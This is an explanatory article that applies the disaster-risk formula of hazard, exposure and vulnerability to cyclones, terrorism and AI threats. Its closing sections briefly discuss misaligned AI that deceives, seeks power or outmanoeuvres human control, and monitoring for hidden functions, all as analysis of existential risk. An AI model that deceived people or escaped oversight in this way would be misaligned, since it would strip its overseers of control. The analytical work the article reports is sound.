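# Hazard, exposure and vulnerability: applying the disaster-risk formula to AI threats

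## How disaster science divides risk

Disaster risk is the loss of life, injury and damage that a community could suffer from events such as floods, storms and earthquakes. People who study or manage it usually divide it into hazard (the source of harm), exposure (the people and property the hazard can reach) and vulnerability (whatever makes them likely to suffer badly if it reaches them). A common shorthand is risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The formula took shape in United Nations work on natural disasters in the 1970s, and writers on existential risk and artificial intelligence have since borrowed it.

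The division is useful because it shows where people can intervene. Hazard-side measures make the harmful event rarer or weaker, while hardening lowers exposure or vulnerability without changing the hazard. Hardening is nearly all that anyone can do against a cyclone. With AI, governments and companies can try to restrict a dangerous capability, or let it spread and fortify whatever it might damage. How much they need to restrict depends on which AI threats hardening alone can reduce to a tolerable level.

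### A village without a warning

Cyclone Sidr struck the southwestern coast of Bangladesh on the night of 15 November 2007, with winds of about 230 km/h, and drove a storm surge of up to six metres ashore in several districts. Three months later, *Hazard Warnings and Compliance with Evacuation Orders* (Paul, 2008) surveyed 257 households in 13 of the villages it had flooded. One of them, Char Khali, had a public cyclone shelter at its centre, but nobody took refuge there. The volunteers who were supposed to announce the storm never did, and most of the villagers were too poor to own a radio or a television. The cyclone killed 74 of the village's 1,043 people.

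The hazard was the storm and its surge, which nobody could have stopped. The exposure was 1,043 people living in the area that flooded. They were vulnerable largely because of poverty, which had cut them off from the broadcasts that reached other people. The shelter was what the UN vocabulary calls capacity, a resource for coping, but it was useless that night without a warning. Paul thought an early warning could have saved most of the dead.

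A person in a raised shelter can be classed as less exposed or less vulnerable, and the choice is partly a matter of convention. The shelter counts as hardening in either case.

### The UN definitions

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) keeps the field's standard vocabulary, which the General Assembly adopted in February 2017. UNDRR's *Hazard* defines a hazard broadly, as any "process, phenomenon or human activity" that may cause death, injury, property damage, social and economic disruption or environmental degradation. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a public guide to the same vocabulary, defines exposure as the presence of people, housing, infrastructure and other tangible assets in hazard-prone areas. Vulnerability consists of the physical, social, economic and environmental characteristics that make people or systems more susceptible to a hazard's impact.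 Capacity consists of the strengths and resources a community can use to manage the risk.

UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) defines disaster risk as the potential loss over a specific period, determined "as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity". "Function" is a weaker claim than "product" because it means only that risk depends on all four factors, without specifying how they combine.

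The same entry defines two more terms that matter when judging whether hardening is enough. Residual risk is the risk that remains even when effective measures are in place, so a society must maintain emergency services to deal with it. Acceptable or tolerable risk is the level of risk a society will put up with, which UNDRR says depends on social, economic, political, cultural, technical and environmental conditions. People have to choose this level because no formula produces it.

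Governments had agreed on the policy behind this vocabulary two years earlier, in the United Nations' *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015-2030*, adopted at a conference in Sendai, Japan, in March 2015. Under paragraph 23, policy should rest on an understanding of disaster risk "in all its dimensions", which are vulnerability, capacity, the exposure of persons and assets, the characteristics of the hazard, and the environment. The framework's fifty paragraphs contain no equation or multiplication. Multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability is a convention of the field, and the framework is not a source for it.

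### Where the multiplication came from

In July 1979 UNDRO, then the UN's disaster relief office, brought scientists and planners to Geneva, partly to resolve inconsistent terminology. According to its *Report of Expert Group*, UNDRO's earlier volumes had multiplied "natural hazard risk" by "damage probability" and called the result vulnerability. E. M. Fournier d'Albe, who worked on earthquakes at UNESCO, multiplied seismic hazard, vulnerability and the value of what was exposed, and called the result risk.

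The group settled on a version close to Fournier d'Albe's. It defined hazard as the probability that a damaging natural phenomenon occurs in a given area within a given period, and vulnerability as the degree of loss, from 0 (no damage) to 1 (total loss). It called the population, buildings, services and economic activity in the area the "elements at risk". Hazard and vulnerability together give a "specific risk", which is multiplied by the elements at risk to give risk. The modern formula is the same, with "exposure" in place of "elements at risk".

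In 1979, "hazard" meant a probability, so it could be multiplied directly in the risk formula. The UN now uses the word for the event itself, such as a storm, so analysts must assign it a number before they can calculate risk.

The formula reached a wider readership through *At Risk*, a textbook by Piers Blaikie, Terry Cannon, Ian Davis and Ben Wisner, who wanted disaster research to pay more attention to poverty and power. *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, from the second edition, gives the formula as R = H × V and calls it a "pseudo-equation". Exposure has no separate term, but the text includes it by counting the people who occupy the space and time of the event. The Asian Disaster Reduction Center (ADRC) publishes a variant that divides hazard times vulnerability by capacity, and offers a plain "function of" as an alternative. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change carried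 exposure and vulnerability into climate science with its 2012 special report on extreme events. None of these versions is a law in the sense that a physical formula is, and Wisner and colleagues acknowledged that theirs was a convenient sketch.

### Why the field turned to exposure and vulnerability

The simplest reason to separate hazard from exposure and vulnerability is that people cannot stop a cyclone or an earthquake. Engineers can dam a river, but for most natural hazards people can change only exposure (who is in the way) and vulnerability (how badly they are harmed).

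Wisner and colleagues reported broad agreement among researchers that earthquakes, eruptions, floods and cyclones had not become more frequent in recent decades, while the number and cost of disasters had climbed. If hazards had not increased, the rise in disasters had to come from society. They also compared rich and poor people facing the same event. Heavy rain can wash away hillside houses in California as well as in Rio de Janeiro or Caracas, but the Californian owner usually has insurance, savings and somewhere else to stay, while the slum dweller may lose home, tools and livelihood in one night.

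Deaths from disasters, by contrast, have fallen steeply over the past century. Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters but investment is needed* attributes the decline to lower vulnerability, helped by warnings that let people leave in time. Deaths fell even though climate change has probably increased the hazard and the world's population has more than quadrupled. In line with this history, governments undertook at Sendai to reduce exposure and vulnerability and to improve preparedness for response and recovery.

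This reasoning does not automatically apply to hazards that people make. A regulator can close a chemical plant, and public health workers eradicated even a natural hazard, smallpox. Disaster planners concentrated on hardening largely because they had no alternative, so their choice does not show that hardening is better when removing the hazard is also possible.

### Cyclone deaths in Bangladesh

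Bangladesh is the usual example of how far hardening can go when the hazard stays the same. Its coast is low and crowded (*Assessing Risks from Cyclones for Human Lives and Livelihoods* gives a density of 723 people per square kilometre), and surges cause most of the deaths. After the cyclone of November 1970, probably the deadliest on record, the government and the Red Crescent built up a warning service that by 2007 had more than 42,000 volunteers with megaphones and hand sirens. By the mid-1990s, 3,976 shelters had been built, though river erosion and neglect took 1,576 of them out of use. Embankments and planted mangrove forest added some protection against the water.

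Haque, Hashizume and colleagues (2012), in *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, put the result at a more than hundredfold fall in deaths between 1970 and 2007. Their list of storms since 1960 includes eight with winds of 200 km/h or more:

| Year | Wind speed (km/h) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 210 | 8,119 |
| 1963 | 203 | 11,520 |
| 1965 | 210 | 20,152 |
| 1970 | 223 | 500,300 |
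| 1991 | 225 | 138,958 |
| 1994 | 200 | 170 |
| 1997 | 225 | 410 |
| 2007 | 250 | 4,234 |

All three storms after 1991 killed fewer people than any of the five before them. If the order were random, this would happen about one time in 56, although 1991 was chosen as the dividing line after seeing the death tolls. The population roughly doubled between 1970 and 2007, so growing exposure cannot explain the fall in deaths.

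The hundredfold figure is uncertain. UNDRR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) puts the 1970 toll at 300,000. For Sidr, Paul gives an official count of 3,406, while Physics World gives up to 10,000. Depending on which estimates are compared, deaths fell by a factor of between 30 and nearly 150. Wisner and colleagues point out that even in Los Angeles, the toll of the 1994 Northridge earthquake ranges from 33 to more than 150, depending on who decides what counts as an earthquake death.

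A more serious problem is that wind speed is a poor measure of the hazard. The 1991 and 1997 storms had the same wind speed, but the 1991 storm killed more than 300 times as many people. Bangladesh cannot have become 300 times safer in six years, so differences in surge height, tide and the stretch of coast hit must account for much of the gap. Two other storms on the list, both of 162 km/h and both after the warning programme had begun, killed 50 people in 1974 and 9,590 in 1988. The 1970 storm and Sidr, in 2007, are probably the best match for place. According to ADRC, Sidr crossed similar areas and was the stronger storm. The 1991 cyclone came ashore near Chittagong, on the other side of the delta.

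Paul's survey found that 33 percent of households sought shelter before Sidr in 2007, and an earlier survey found that 30.5 percent did in 1991. The government's estimate for 2007 was 40 percent, but even on that figure the share of people who stayed home fell by only about a seventh, while deaths fell by 97 percent. Evacuation alone cannot explain the fall in deaths unless the people who left in 2007 were overwhelmingly those who would otherwise have drowned. Sturdier houses, embankments, the mangroves that took the brunt of Sidr and a less deadly surge may have contributed, and the Global Assessment Report also credits better schooling, health care and sanitation and a decline in poverty. Haque and colleagues concede that no scientific evidence isolates the precise effect of shelters, embankments or awareness campaigns.

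Still, hardening very probably accounts for much of the reduction in deaths. Of the households Paul studied, 52 percent of those within a mile of a shelter evacuated, compared with 8 percent of those farther away. Among people who trusted the warning, 73 percent evacuated, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Less than six months after Sidr, Cyclone Nargis hit Myanmar, on the same bay, with winds above 200 km/h. Forecasters abroad had seen it coming for days, but little of the warning reached the coast, and more than 140,000 people died or were presumed dead.

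Bangladesh's success in saving lives has limits that matter for what "tolerable" means. Sidr destroyed more than 500,000 homes and cost about $1.7 billion, roughly three percent of the country's annual output. The protections have also faced few very strong cyclones. Alam (2026), in *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters*, counts Sidr as the only Category 4 cyclone to make landfall in Bangladesh since 1991, and finds many older coastal residents still unwilling to use the shelters. Qiu et al. (2025) warn that rising seas and stronger storms could put the people behind today's embankments at greater risk, in which case more hardening would be needed.

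### Man-made hazards and deliberate attack

The Sendai Framework covers disasters caused by "natural or man-made hazards", as well as environmental, technological and biological hazards. UNDRR gives dam failures, factory explosions and chemical spills as examples of technological hazards, and an accident with an AI system would fit fairly easily in that category.

Attacks fit the UN definition of "hazard" less well, because UNDRR's note on the term excludes armed conflict and other "situations of social instability or tension" that fall under international humanitarian law and national legislation. The definition therefore covers a dam that bursts through bad maintenance but not one that an army blows up, although the people downstream need the same sirens and high ground in either case. Ordinary crime is harder to classify. A fraud ring satisfies the definition, since it is a human activity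 that causes economic loss, but the note does not mention crime by name.

The exclusion looks mostly like a division of labour between bodies of law, and anyone can still use the three factors to think about an attack. The substantive difficulty is intent. A burglar, a hacker or a hostile state looks for weaknesses, whereas a cyclone does not pick out a village because its warning siren is broken. Security specialists usually use "threat" to mean a hazard that seeks out vulnerabilities in this way. Because attackers choose their targets, hardening one may send them to the next.

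The meaning of exposure also changes for AI threats. The UN definition refers to tangible assets in hazard-prone areas, which can be marked on a map. A bank account that a thief can reach from any continent isn't in an area of that kind.

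## Calculating with the formula, and where multiplication fails

Multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability a single time gives the right answer only if every storm is the same size. Real coasts get a small surge every few years and a huge one perhaps once in a lifetime, and the huge one destroys a much larger share of the buildings it reaches. Risk modellers therefore work out the loss for each size of event and add up the results:

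expected annual loss = the sum, over all sizes of event, of (events of that size per year × value exposed × share of that value lost)

The frequency represents the hazard, and the share lost represents vulnerability. That share rises with the intensity of the event, so modellers draw it as a curve, usually called a vulnerability function or damage curve. The developers of CLIMADA, an open-source program for these calculations, prefer the term "impact function" because some events bring gains as well as damage.

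Take an invented town with $100 million of buildings near the sea:

| Height of surge | Frequency | Share of value lost | Loss per event | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | once in 10 years | 2% | $2 million | $200,000 |
| 3 metres | once in 50 years | 20% | $20 million | $400,000 |
| 5 metres | once in 200 years | 60% | $60 million | $300,000 |

The expected loss is $900,000 a year, although in most years the town loses nothing. An embankment that held back surges of up to three metres would cut the average to $300,000, but a five-metre surge would still cost $60 million. Sturdier buildings that halved the damage at every surge height would cut the average only to $450,000, but would cut the worst loss to $30 million. Both measures are forms of hardening, and the average alone is not enough to decide which is better.

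Modellers often plot the same information as an exceedance curve, which shows how often losses reach or pass each amount. On average, the town loses at least $2 million once in 8 years, at least $20 million once in 40 years and $60 million once in 200. The area under the curve is the expected annual loss. GFDRR's *Impact and risk*, a guide from a disaster-reduction partnership that the World Bank manages, explains how to estimate this area from only a few sizes of event. Rectangles drawn below the curve give a lower bound, rectangles drawn above it give an upper bound, and the estimate is the midpoint between the two.

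The frequencies are hard to estimate because, as GFDRR puts it, "most disasters that could happen have not happened yet". Modellers fill the gaps in the record with simulated storms and earthquakes, which they base on physics and long-run statistics. Nobody has an equivalent of either for attackers using AI, so any figure for those threats will be much rougher.

### Indices that combine scores

Agencies that compare whole countries rarely have damage curves for every hazard, so they combine scores instead. The INFORM Risk Index, a joint project of the European Commission and UN and humanitarian partners, covers 191 countries. INFORM's *Methodology* starts from the usual product and adapts it:

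risk = ∛(hazard and exposure × vulnerability × lack of coping capacity)

Each of the three factors is scored from 0 to 10, and the cube root makes the result their geometric mean. A country with scores of 8, 4 and 2 has a risk of 4, the cube root of 64. Halving any one of its scores lowers the risk to about 3.2, a fall of 21 percent. If any score is zero, so is the risk. INFORM multiplies by capacity's score because it measures the lack of capacity, whereas ADRC divides by capacity.

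The WorldRiskIndex has only two factors. Its publisher is Bündnis Entwicklung Hilft, an alliance of German aid organisations, which now works on it with Ruhr University Bochum. Bündnis Entwicklung Hilft's *Methodological Notes of the WorldRiskIndex* (2021) give the older formula, a plain product of exposure and vulnerability. Since 2022 the publishers have taken the square root of that product, and Bündnis Entwicklung Hilft's *WorldRiskReport 2026* keeps this version:

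risk = √(exposure × vulnerability)

The two formulas give different results for the Philippines. Angelo's *PHL tops global disaster risk index for 17th year* reports the country's 2025 scores as 39.99 for exposure and 54.20 for vulnerability, which give a risk of 46.56 under the current formula. The older formula would have given 21.67. The country ranked first again in 2026, with a risk of 46.69, according to Xinhua's *Philippines tops global disaster-risk ranking* (2026).

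Taking the root does not reorder the countries, because a larger product always has a larger root. Yet the 2022 revision moved the United States from low risk to very high risk, so other changes must have been responsible. One was that the new index counts exposure using both the share of a population in danger and the absolute number of people, while the old index used only the share. *WorldRiskReport 2022* (Atwii, Sandvik and colleagues, 2022) points out that sea-level rise threatens 25.56 percent of people in Vanuatu, or just under 65,000, but only 0.56 percent in China, or almost eight million.

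Atwii and colleagues say they chose the geometric mean because it rewards countries for reducing their deficits evenly. On a scale where high scores are bad, it rewards uneven reductions instead. A country with two scores of 60 gets a mean of 50 if it lowers both to 50, but a better mean of 49 if it lowers only one, to 40. INFORM's developers avoid this problem at some levels of their index by flipping the scores before taking a geometric mean and then flipping the result back, which gives the worse score more weight (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024, *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*). Scores of 2 and 8 then average 6, instead of 4 without the flip or 5 with an ordinary mean. The auditors found INFORM's final scores robust to changes in aggregation and weighting, but that finding covers only one index. Bekaert, Fonton and colleagues (2025) find that climate-risk indices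 in general differ so much in definitions, data and formulas that they are often hard to compare.

The indices help aid agencies decide which countries to look at first. They are less useful for judging hardening, because neither separates the hazard from exposure. INFORM merges the two, and the WorldRiskIndex includes the intensity of events in its exposure score. The indices also don't provide independent evidence that hardening works. Atwii and colleagues cite South Korea and Italy as countries whose low vulnerability keeps risk down despite very high exposure, but any index that multiplies exposure by vulnerability would give that result.

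### An example with a thousand organisations

Expected loss is a better guide because it is measured in dollars or lives. Suppose attackers can reach the computer systems of 1,000 organisations and attack each one 10 times a year. If 2% of the attacks succeed and each success costs the victim $50,000, the 10,000 attacks lead to 200 successes and a loss of $10 million a year. The hazard is the number of attacks per organisation, the exposure is the number of organisations, and the vulnerability is the success rate multiplied by the cost of each success.

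| Situation | Attacks on each | Organisations exposed | Success rate | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1,000 | 2% | $10 million |
| Exposure halved | 10 | 500 | 2% | $5 million |
| Success rate also quartered | 10 | 500 | 0.5% | $1.25 million |
| Attacks then rise tenfold | 100 | 500 | 0.5% | $12.5 million |

Halving any one of the factors would halve the loss. This includes the $50,000, which better backups might reduce. Halving exposure and quartering the success rate together cut the loss to one eighth. If attacks then rose eightfold, the loss would return to its original level, and if they rose tenfold, the organisations would be worse off than before they made either change.

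Halving any factor halves the risk, so the formula alone doesn't show which one to reduce. The choice depends partly on how far each factor can fall. Organisations that need the internet to do business cannot cut their exposure to zero, but they may be able to stop nearly all attacks from succeeding. The choice also depends on what each reduction costs. If $1 million buys either a halving of exposure or a cut in the attack success rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, halving exposure saves $5 million and cutting the success rate saves $2.5 million.

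The value of each measure also depends on what is already in place. Quartering the success rate saves $7.5 million a year if it comes first, but only $3.75 million if exposure has already been halved. Changing one factor may also change another. A new embankment can encourage people to build behind it, and a company that feels safe may put more of its systems online. Attackers may respond to defenders' measures as well.

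### The test for hardening

This reference applies one test to each AI threat. The test is its own and not a standard of the field: **with the hazard held fixed, can attainable hardening bring the loss to a tolerable level?**

Holding the hazard fixed means assuming that nobody suppresses the AI capability behind it. The calculation should use the number of attacks expected once the capability is in wide use, which may be far above last year's number. Suppose the public would tolerate losses of up to $2 million a year in the example above. The hardened organisations stay within that limit at 10 attacks each but exceed it at 100. To stay within it at 100, they would have to cut the attacks' success rate from 0.5 percent to 0.08 percent, so the assessment has to establish whether they can.

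"Attainable" excludes protection that exists only in theory. A security update counts only for the organisations that install it, and a measure that nobody will pay for doesn't count at all. The best evidence that a measure is attainable is that people have already made it work at scale.

UNDRR says that communities and other stakeholders should set the tolerable level of loss, and the losses they already accept from similar threats are a reasonable guide. The level has to cover the worst plausible year as well as the average one, as the town with the embankment shows. By this standard, Bangladesh's cyclone defences come much closer to the tolerable level for deaths than for property damage.

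A threat meets the "mainly by hardening" test if hardening would be enough on its own, or would leave only a small gap for measures that reduce the hazard to close. If the loss would still be intolerable after all attainable hardening, someone has to make the hazard rarer or weaker.

### Cox's critique

Holding the hazard fixed is a simplification, because human attackers may change their plans when defences change. Terrorism specialists have argued about how much this matters. The US Department of Homeland Security used methods based on the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence to decide which infrastructure to protect. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. Consequence therefore covers both what is exposed and how badly it is damaged.

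Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) that the formula can misdirect spending. It leaves out correlations between the factors, and users cannot simply add together the risks they calculate for separate targets. The scores do not show how best to divide a budget. Cox also considered the numbers subjective and ambiguous.

Correlation between the number of attacks and their success rate can by itself cause large errors. Two sites might average five attacks a year each, with success rates that average 50 percent. Multiplying the averages gives five successful attacks a year across both sites. But if nine attacks fall on a weak site where 90 percent succeed, and one falls on a strong site where 10 percent succeed, the true figure is 8.2. If the strong site receives the nine attacks instead, the figure is 1.8, even though the averages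 are the same.

Attackers who look for weak targets create exactly this kind of correlation. Take 100 equal targets and one attack a year, with a 50 percent chance of success and a loss of 10 if it succeeds. The expected loss is 5. Now the defenders harden half the targets, so that an attack on one of those succeeds only 10 percent of the time:

| What the attacker does | Expected loss after hardening |
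|---|---|
| Picks a target at random | 3 |
| Inspects two at random and attacks the weaker | about 4 |
| Always finds a soft target | 5 |

If an attacker always finds a soft target, hardening even 99 of the 100 targets achieves nothing, because the attacker goes for the last one. The loss falls only when the defenders harden all 100, and then it drops straight to 1. The formula's answer of 3 is right if attacks are random. With selective attackers, average protection matters less than how many weak targets remain and how easily attackers can find them.

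### Misleading attack records

Past attacks can mislead defenders even when the records are accurate. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, invented an example with two types of attack, A and B, and two groups of attackers, one elite and one ordinary:

| Attackers | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
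| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Both together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as well as A for both elite and ordinary attackers. A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because elite attackers have mostly been using it. A defender who sees only that row will conclude that A is four times as likely to succeed and will spend the budget on stopping it. If the new defences push everyone towards B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

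In another of their examples, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, with a 60 percent chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting either death toll to 200,000. Heavy protection against B is the better choice if the attacker simply picks the plan with the better odds. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, light protection against both saves more lives on average, 576,000 compared with 540,000 for heavy protection against B alone, because there is a 40 percent chance that the attacker will learn B would fail and switch to A.

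### When hardening deters

Attackers' choices can also make hardening work better than the formula predicts. Suppose the attacker facing the 100 targets has expenses to cover, and so attacks only if the chance of success is at least 40 percent. If hardening lowers that chance to 10 percent for all 100 targets, the attacker gives up, and the loss falls to zero instead of the 1 that the formula predicts.

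Hardening half of the targets can have the same effect if the attacker cannot tell which half. An attack on a random target then has a 30 percent chance of success, which is too low for the attacker to try, so the soft targets are protected too. If the attacker can see which targets are soft, an attack on one of those still has a 50 percent chance of success, so the expected loss stays at 5 and the spending saves nothing.

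Brown and Cox also claim that the defender's risk in their two-plan example is lowest when the attacker can check both plans in advance, since 28 percent of the time the attacker would find that neither works and not attack. On their own figures, this gives the fewest attacks but not the lowest risk. An attacker who can't check either plan tries B and succeeds 60 percent of the time. An attacker who can check both goes ahead only when a plan is certain to work, and so succeeds in the other 72 percent of cases. Evidence of strong defences can put attackers off, but a chance to search for the weak spot helps them.

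### The replies to Cox

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the formula in 2010, calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". After Brown and Cox criticized that view, Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when estimating the probability of attack, and that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

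The general claim is right, but the examples given for it do not show how often the formula goes wrong in practice. For a single target and at most one attack, expected loss is by definition the probability of attack, times the probability that an attack succeeds, times the average damage from a success. The error comes from estimating the probability of attack once and not updating it when the defences change. An analyst who re-estimates that probability for each set of defences can still multiply the three terms.

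In Cox's alternative, the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that leaves the attacker with the least attractive options. This requires assumptions about what the attacker wants and knows. Where those are too uncertain, Brown and Cox recommend planning for the worst of the plausible attackers. That can be too pessimistic. Applied to the 100 targets, it would put the value of hardening half of them at zero, even though many criminals send the same attack to every target and exploit whichever ones are vulnerable. Each threat therefore needs its own estimate of how selective the attackers are.

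### Losses that strike together

Weaknesses that many targets share cause a different problem, even if attackers choose at random. In the example of the 1,000 organisations, 200 attacks succeed in an average year. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, the yearly loss will be between about $8.6 million and $11.4 million in 19 years out of 20, which insurers could easily cover.

Now suppose all 1,000 run the same software, and once in 20 years someone finds a flaw that gives access to all of them at once. There aren't enough specialists to repair so many systems at the same time, so the damage comes to $200,000 each instead of $50,000. The average loss is again $10 million a year, but it comes from a single $200 million loss every 20 years. A society might tolerate the steady losses but not the sudden one. UNDRR calls risk from frequent, minor events "extensive" and risk from rare,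 severe events "intensive."

Hardening also works differently when the organisations share a flaw. One update from the software maker can protect all of them, which is far cheaper than improving 1,000 separate defences. But if the update arrives a week late, all of them remain vulnerable for that extra week.

Assessing targets one at a time also misses what happens when they depend on each other. Brown and Cox give the example of an electricity grid, where the loss of one substation matters much less than whether it sets off a blackout like the one that hit the northeastern United States in 2003. Two substations may each be able to carry the other's load. Losing either one then costs little and losing both blacks out a city, so adding up their separate risks would badly understate the danger. (Contagious disease departs from simple multiplication in another way, because an outbreak can die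 out once transmission falls below a threshold.)

### Scores that only rank

Multiplication also fails if the numbers only rank things. UNDRR illustrates one way of rating hazards with a matrix in which analysts score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 each, then multiply the two scores. A likelihood score of 4 means a hazard is more likely than one scored 2, but not necessarily twice as likely.

Suppose each step up on either scale represents a tenfold increase. A likelihood of 1 means once in 10,000 years and 5 means every year, while an impact of 1 means $10,000 and 5 means $100 million. A catastrophe with the lowest likelihood and the highest impact scores 1 × 5 = 5, and its expected loss is $10,000 a year. A $1 million accident that happens once in 1,000 years scores 2 × 3 = 6, so the matrix ranks it above the catastrophe, although its expected loss is only $1,000 a year. Numbering the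 scales from 0 to 4 would keep the levels in the same order, but the catastrophe would then score zero.

The large indices are built more carefully, but they have a milder version of the same problem. Atwii and colleagues replace their indicators' raw values with numbers based on rank, so a country with twice another's score does not necessarily face twice the risk. INFORM's 2024 edition included two conflict indicators that only ranked intensity. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek warned that combining such indicators "loses its statistical meaning" unless the steps between the values are equal. INFORM's developers had used expert judgement to convert the ranks to another scale, and planned to replace both indicators in the next edition.

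Analysts who lack good data can still avoid the problem by making rough estimates in real units. "Between once in 100 years and once in 1,000 years" is a wide range, but multiplying it by a loss in dollars gives a meaningful range for the expected annual loss.

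## How the formula has been applied to existential risk and AI

An existential risk is one that could lead to human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Since about 2016, researchers have applied the disaster formula to such risks, including those from AI, but they disagree about where AI belongs in it. Some treat an AI system as the hazard, some as a vulnerability, and some as a process that alters every factor. This choice determines which measures count as hardening.

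Early writers on existential risk usually started from one terrible event and traced its effects, for example from nuclear war to firestorms, soot in the stratosphere and famine. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Sundaram and Mani (2025) call this approach "hazard-centric" and report that later researchers have paid more attention to weaknesses in the systems such an event would hit.

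### AI as a vulnerability

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024; first appeared in 2018) treated existential risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

"Governing Boring Apocalypses" states that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". The hazard comes from outside a society, while the vulnerability is a weakness in its politics, economy or laws. Exposure is the "interface" where the two meet. The UN definition of exposure is easier to work with because it covers things an analyst can count, such as the people and buildings that a flood might reach.

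Liu and his co-authors wanted researchers to look beyond spectacular hazards. They argued that a minor shock could bring down a civilisation that already had deep weaknesses, such as dependence on a few staple crops. They sorted vulnerabilities and exposures into four types, according to how they come about:

| Type | Example of a vulnerability | Example of an exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological (comes with existing) | Needing a steady supply of food, water and air | Living on a planet with supervolcanoes |
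| Passive (through inaction or an indirect link) | Having no defence against asteroids | Nuclear power, synthetic biology and AI |
| Active (through careless action or a direct link) | Security flaws in widely used computer chips | Deforestation |
| Intentional (someone maintains it on purpose) | Keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning | Keeping nuclear weapons for deterrence |

Passive, active and intentional vulnerabilities correspond to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention. The typology is meant to show where law and policy can help. For example, a government can change how it keeps its missiles, but it cannot remove the human need for food.

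Liu and colleagues also list "misaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people wanted, as an intended vulnerability. By their own definitions, negligence seems a better fit, because developers build AI systems on purpose but hardly anyone would misalign one on purpose. The table also lists AI as an indirect exposure, and elsewhere they name it among the technologies that pose existential hazards, so AI appears under all three factors. That is harmless in a list of concerns, but an analyst who entered the same danger three times in a calculation would overstate the risk.

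Their account of AI's indirect effects is more useful. Better AI surveillance might help governments catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a dictatorship control its people, or weaken deterrence by revealing hidden nuclear forces. Propaganda and job losses from AI might damage international cooperation so badly that governments could no longer deal with other dangers, such as climate change.

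They concede that exposure and vulnerability matter little for the most extreme hazards. Their examples are a physics experiment that makes our part of space uninhabitable and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. If an event would reach everyone and kill everyone it reached, exposure and vulnerability are at their maximum and nobody can lower them, so the only way to reduce the risk is to make the event less likely.

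They do not name superintelligent AI as one of these exceptions, but they say the usual worry is that it could outmanoeuvre every human attempt to control it. A system that capable would be an exception, while a weaker one that people could still detect and shut down would not. So whether hardening can help against a misaligned AI depends on how capable the AI is compared with the people and systems defending against it.

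Sundaram and Mani describe a 2025 study in which ÓhÉigeartaigh separated human-caused existential risks from natural ones. He rated the existential potential of volcanoes, asteroids and space weather as low. He found more uncertainty about AI, biological agents, nuclear war and climate change, and concluded that these risks deserve work on prevention as well as mitigation.

Liu and colleagues suggest that adaptation may be better than reducing hazards, partly because it can begin immediately. They also warn that attempts to fix one weakness can create others. But they use the formula to organise examples and do not estimate how much any measure would reduce a risk, so their paper cannot show whether hardening is enough.

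### AI as the hazard

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), the machine-learning researchers Hendrycks and Mazeika place the hazard much closer to the AI system itself. They call the risk equation "notional". In their version, "hazard" means how severe and how common the danger is, and the multiplication sign means only that the factors interact.

They assign four areas of AI safety research to the three factors:

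| Research area | What it tries to do | Factor it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Make AI systems less inclined to deceive people, seek power or pursue harmful goals | Hazard |
| Monitoring | Detect malicious use, hidden functions and unexpected goals | Exposure |
| Robustness | Help AI systems withstand adversaries and unusual situations | Vulnerability |
| Systemic safety | Reduce wider problems, such as malicious uses of AI and poor decision-making | All three |

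The assignments make sense if the concern is an AI system and the organisation running it. Monitoring lets the operators notice strange behaviour before the system becomes more dangerous. An alarm lowers exposure only if people act on it, as with cyclone warnings in Bangladesh.

The same research affects different factors when criminals use someone else's model to attack a bank. Robustness might make the model harder to trick into helping the criminals, and monitoring might lead its provider to close their account. Both would reduce the number of attacks the bank faces, so both reduce the hazard. The bank's own defences belong under systemic safety. Research that lowers "vulnerability" in this scheme may therefore leave society no better able to withstand attacks.

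Their list of possible hazards from advanced AI also includes some conditions that disaster researchers would call vulnerabilities. One is "enfeeblement", in which people hand so many important tasks to machines that they lose the knowledge needed to govern themselves. Another is a decline in people's ability to reason, caused by misinformation and manipulative AI. Either would leave a society less able to withstand other hazards.

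### When nobody can cope

Hendrycks and Mazeika also extend the equation to cover recovery:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope

This resembles the ADRC formula, which divides by capacity. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that if people lost control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero. They conclude that the risk of an existential catastrophe is limitless, because such catastrophes are permanent by definition.

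The arithmetic is simple. Suppose hazard, exposure and vulnerability multiply to 10. If the ability to cope is 2, the risk is 5. At 0.1 the risk is 100, and at 0.001 it is 10,000. The result grows without limit as the ability to cope approaches zero. (At exactly zero the division has no answer, so "infinite risk" is shorthand for this growth.)

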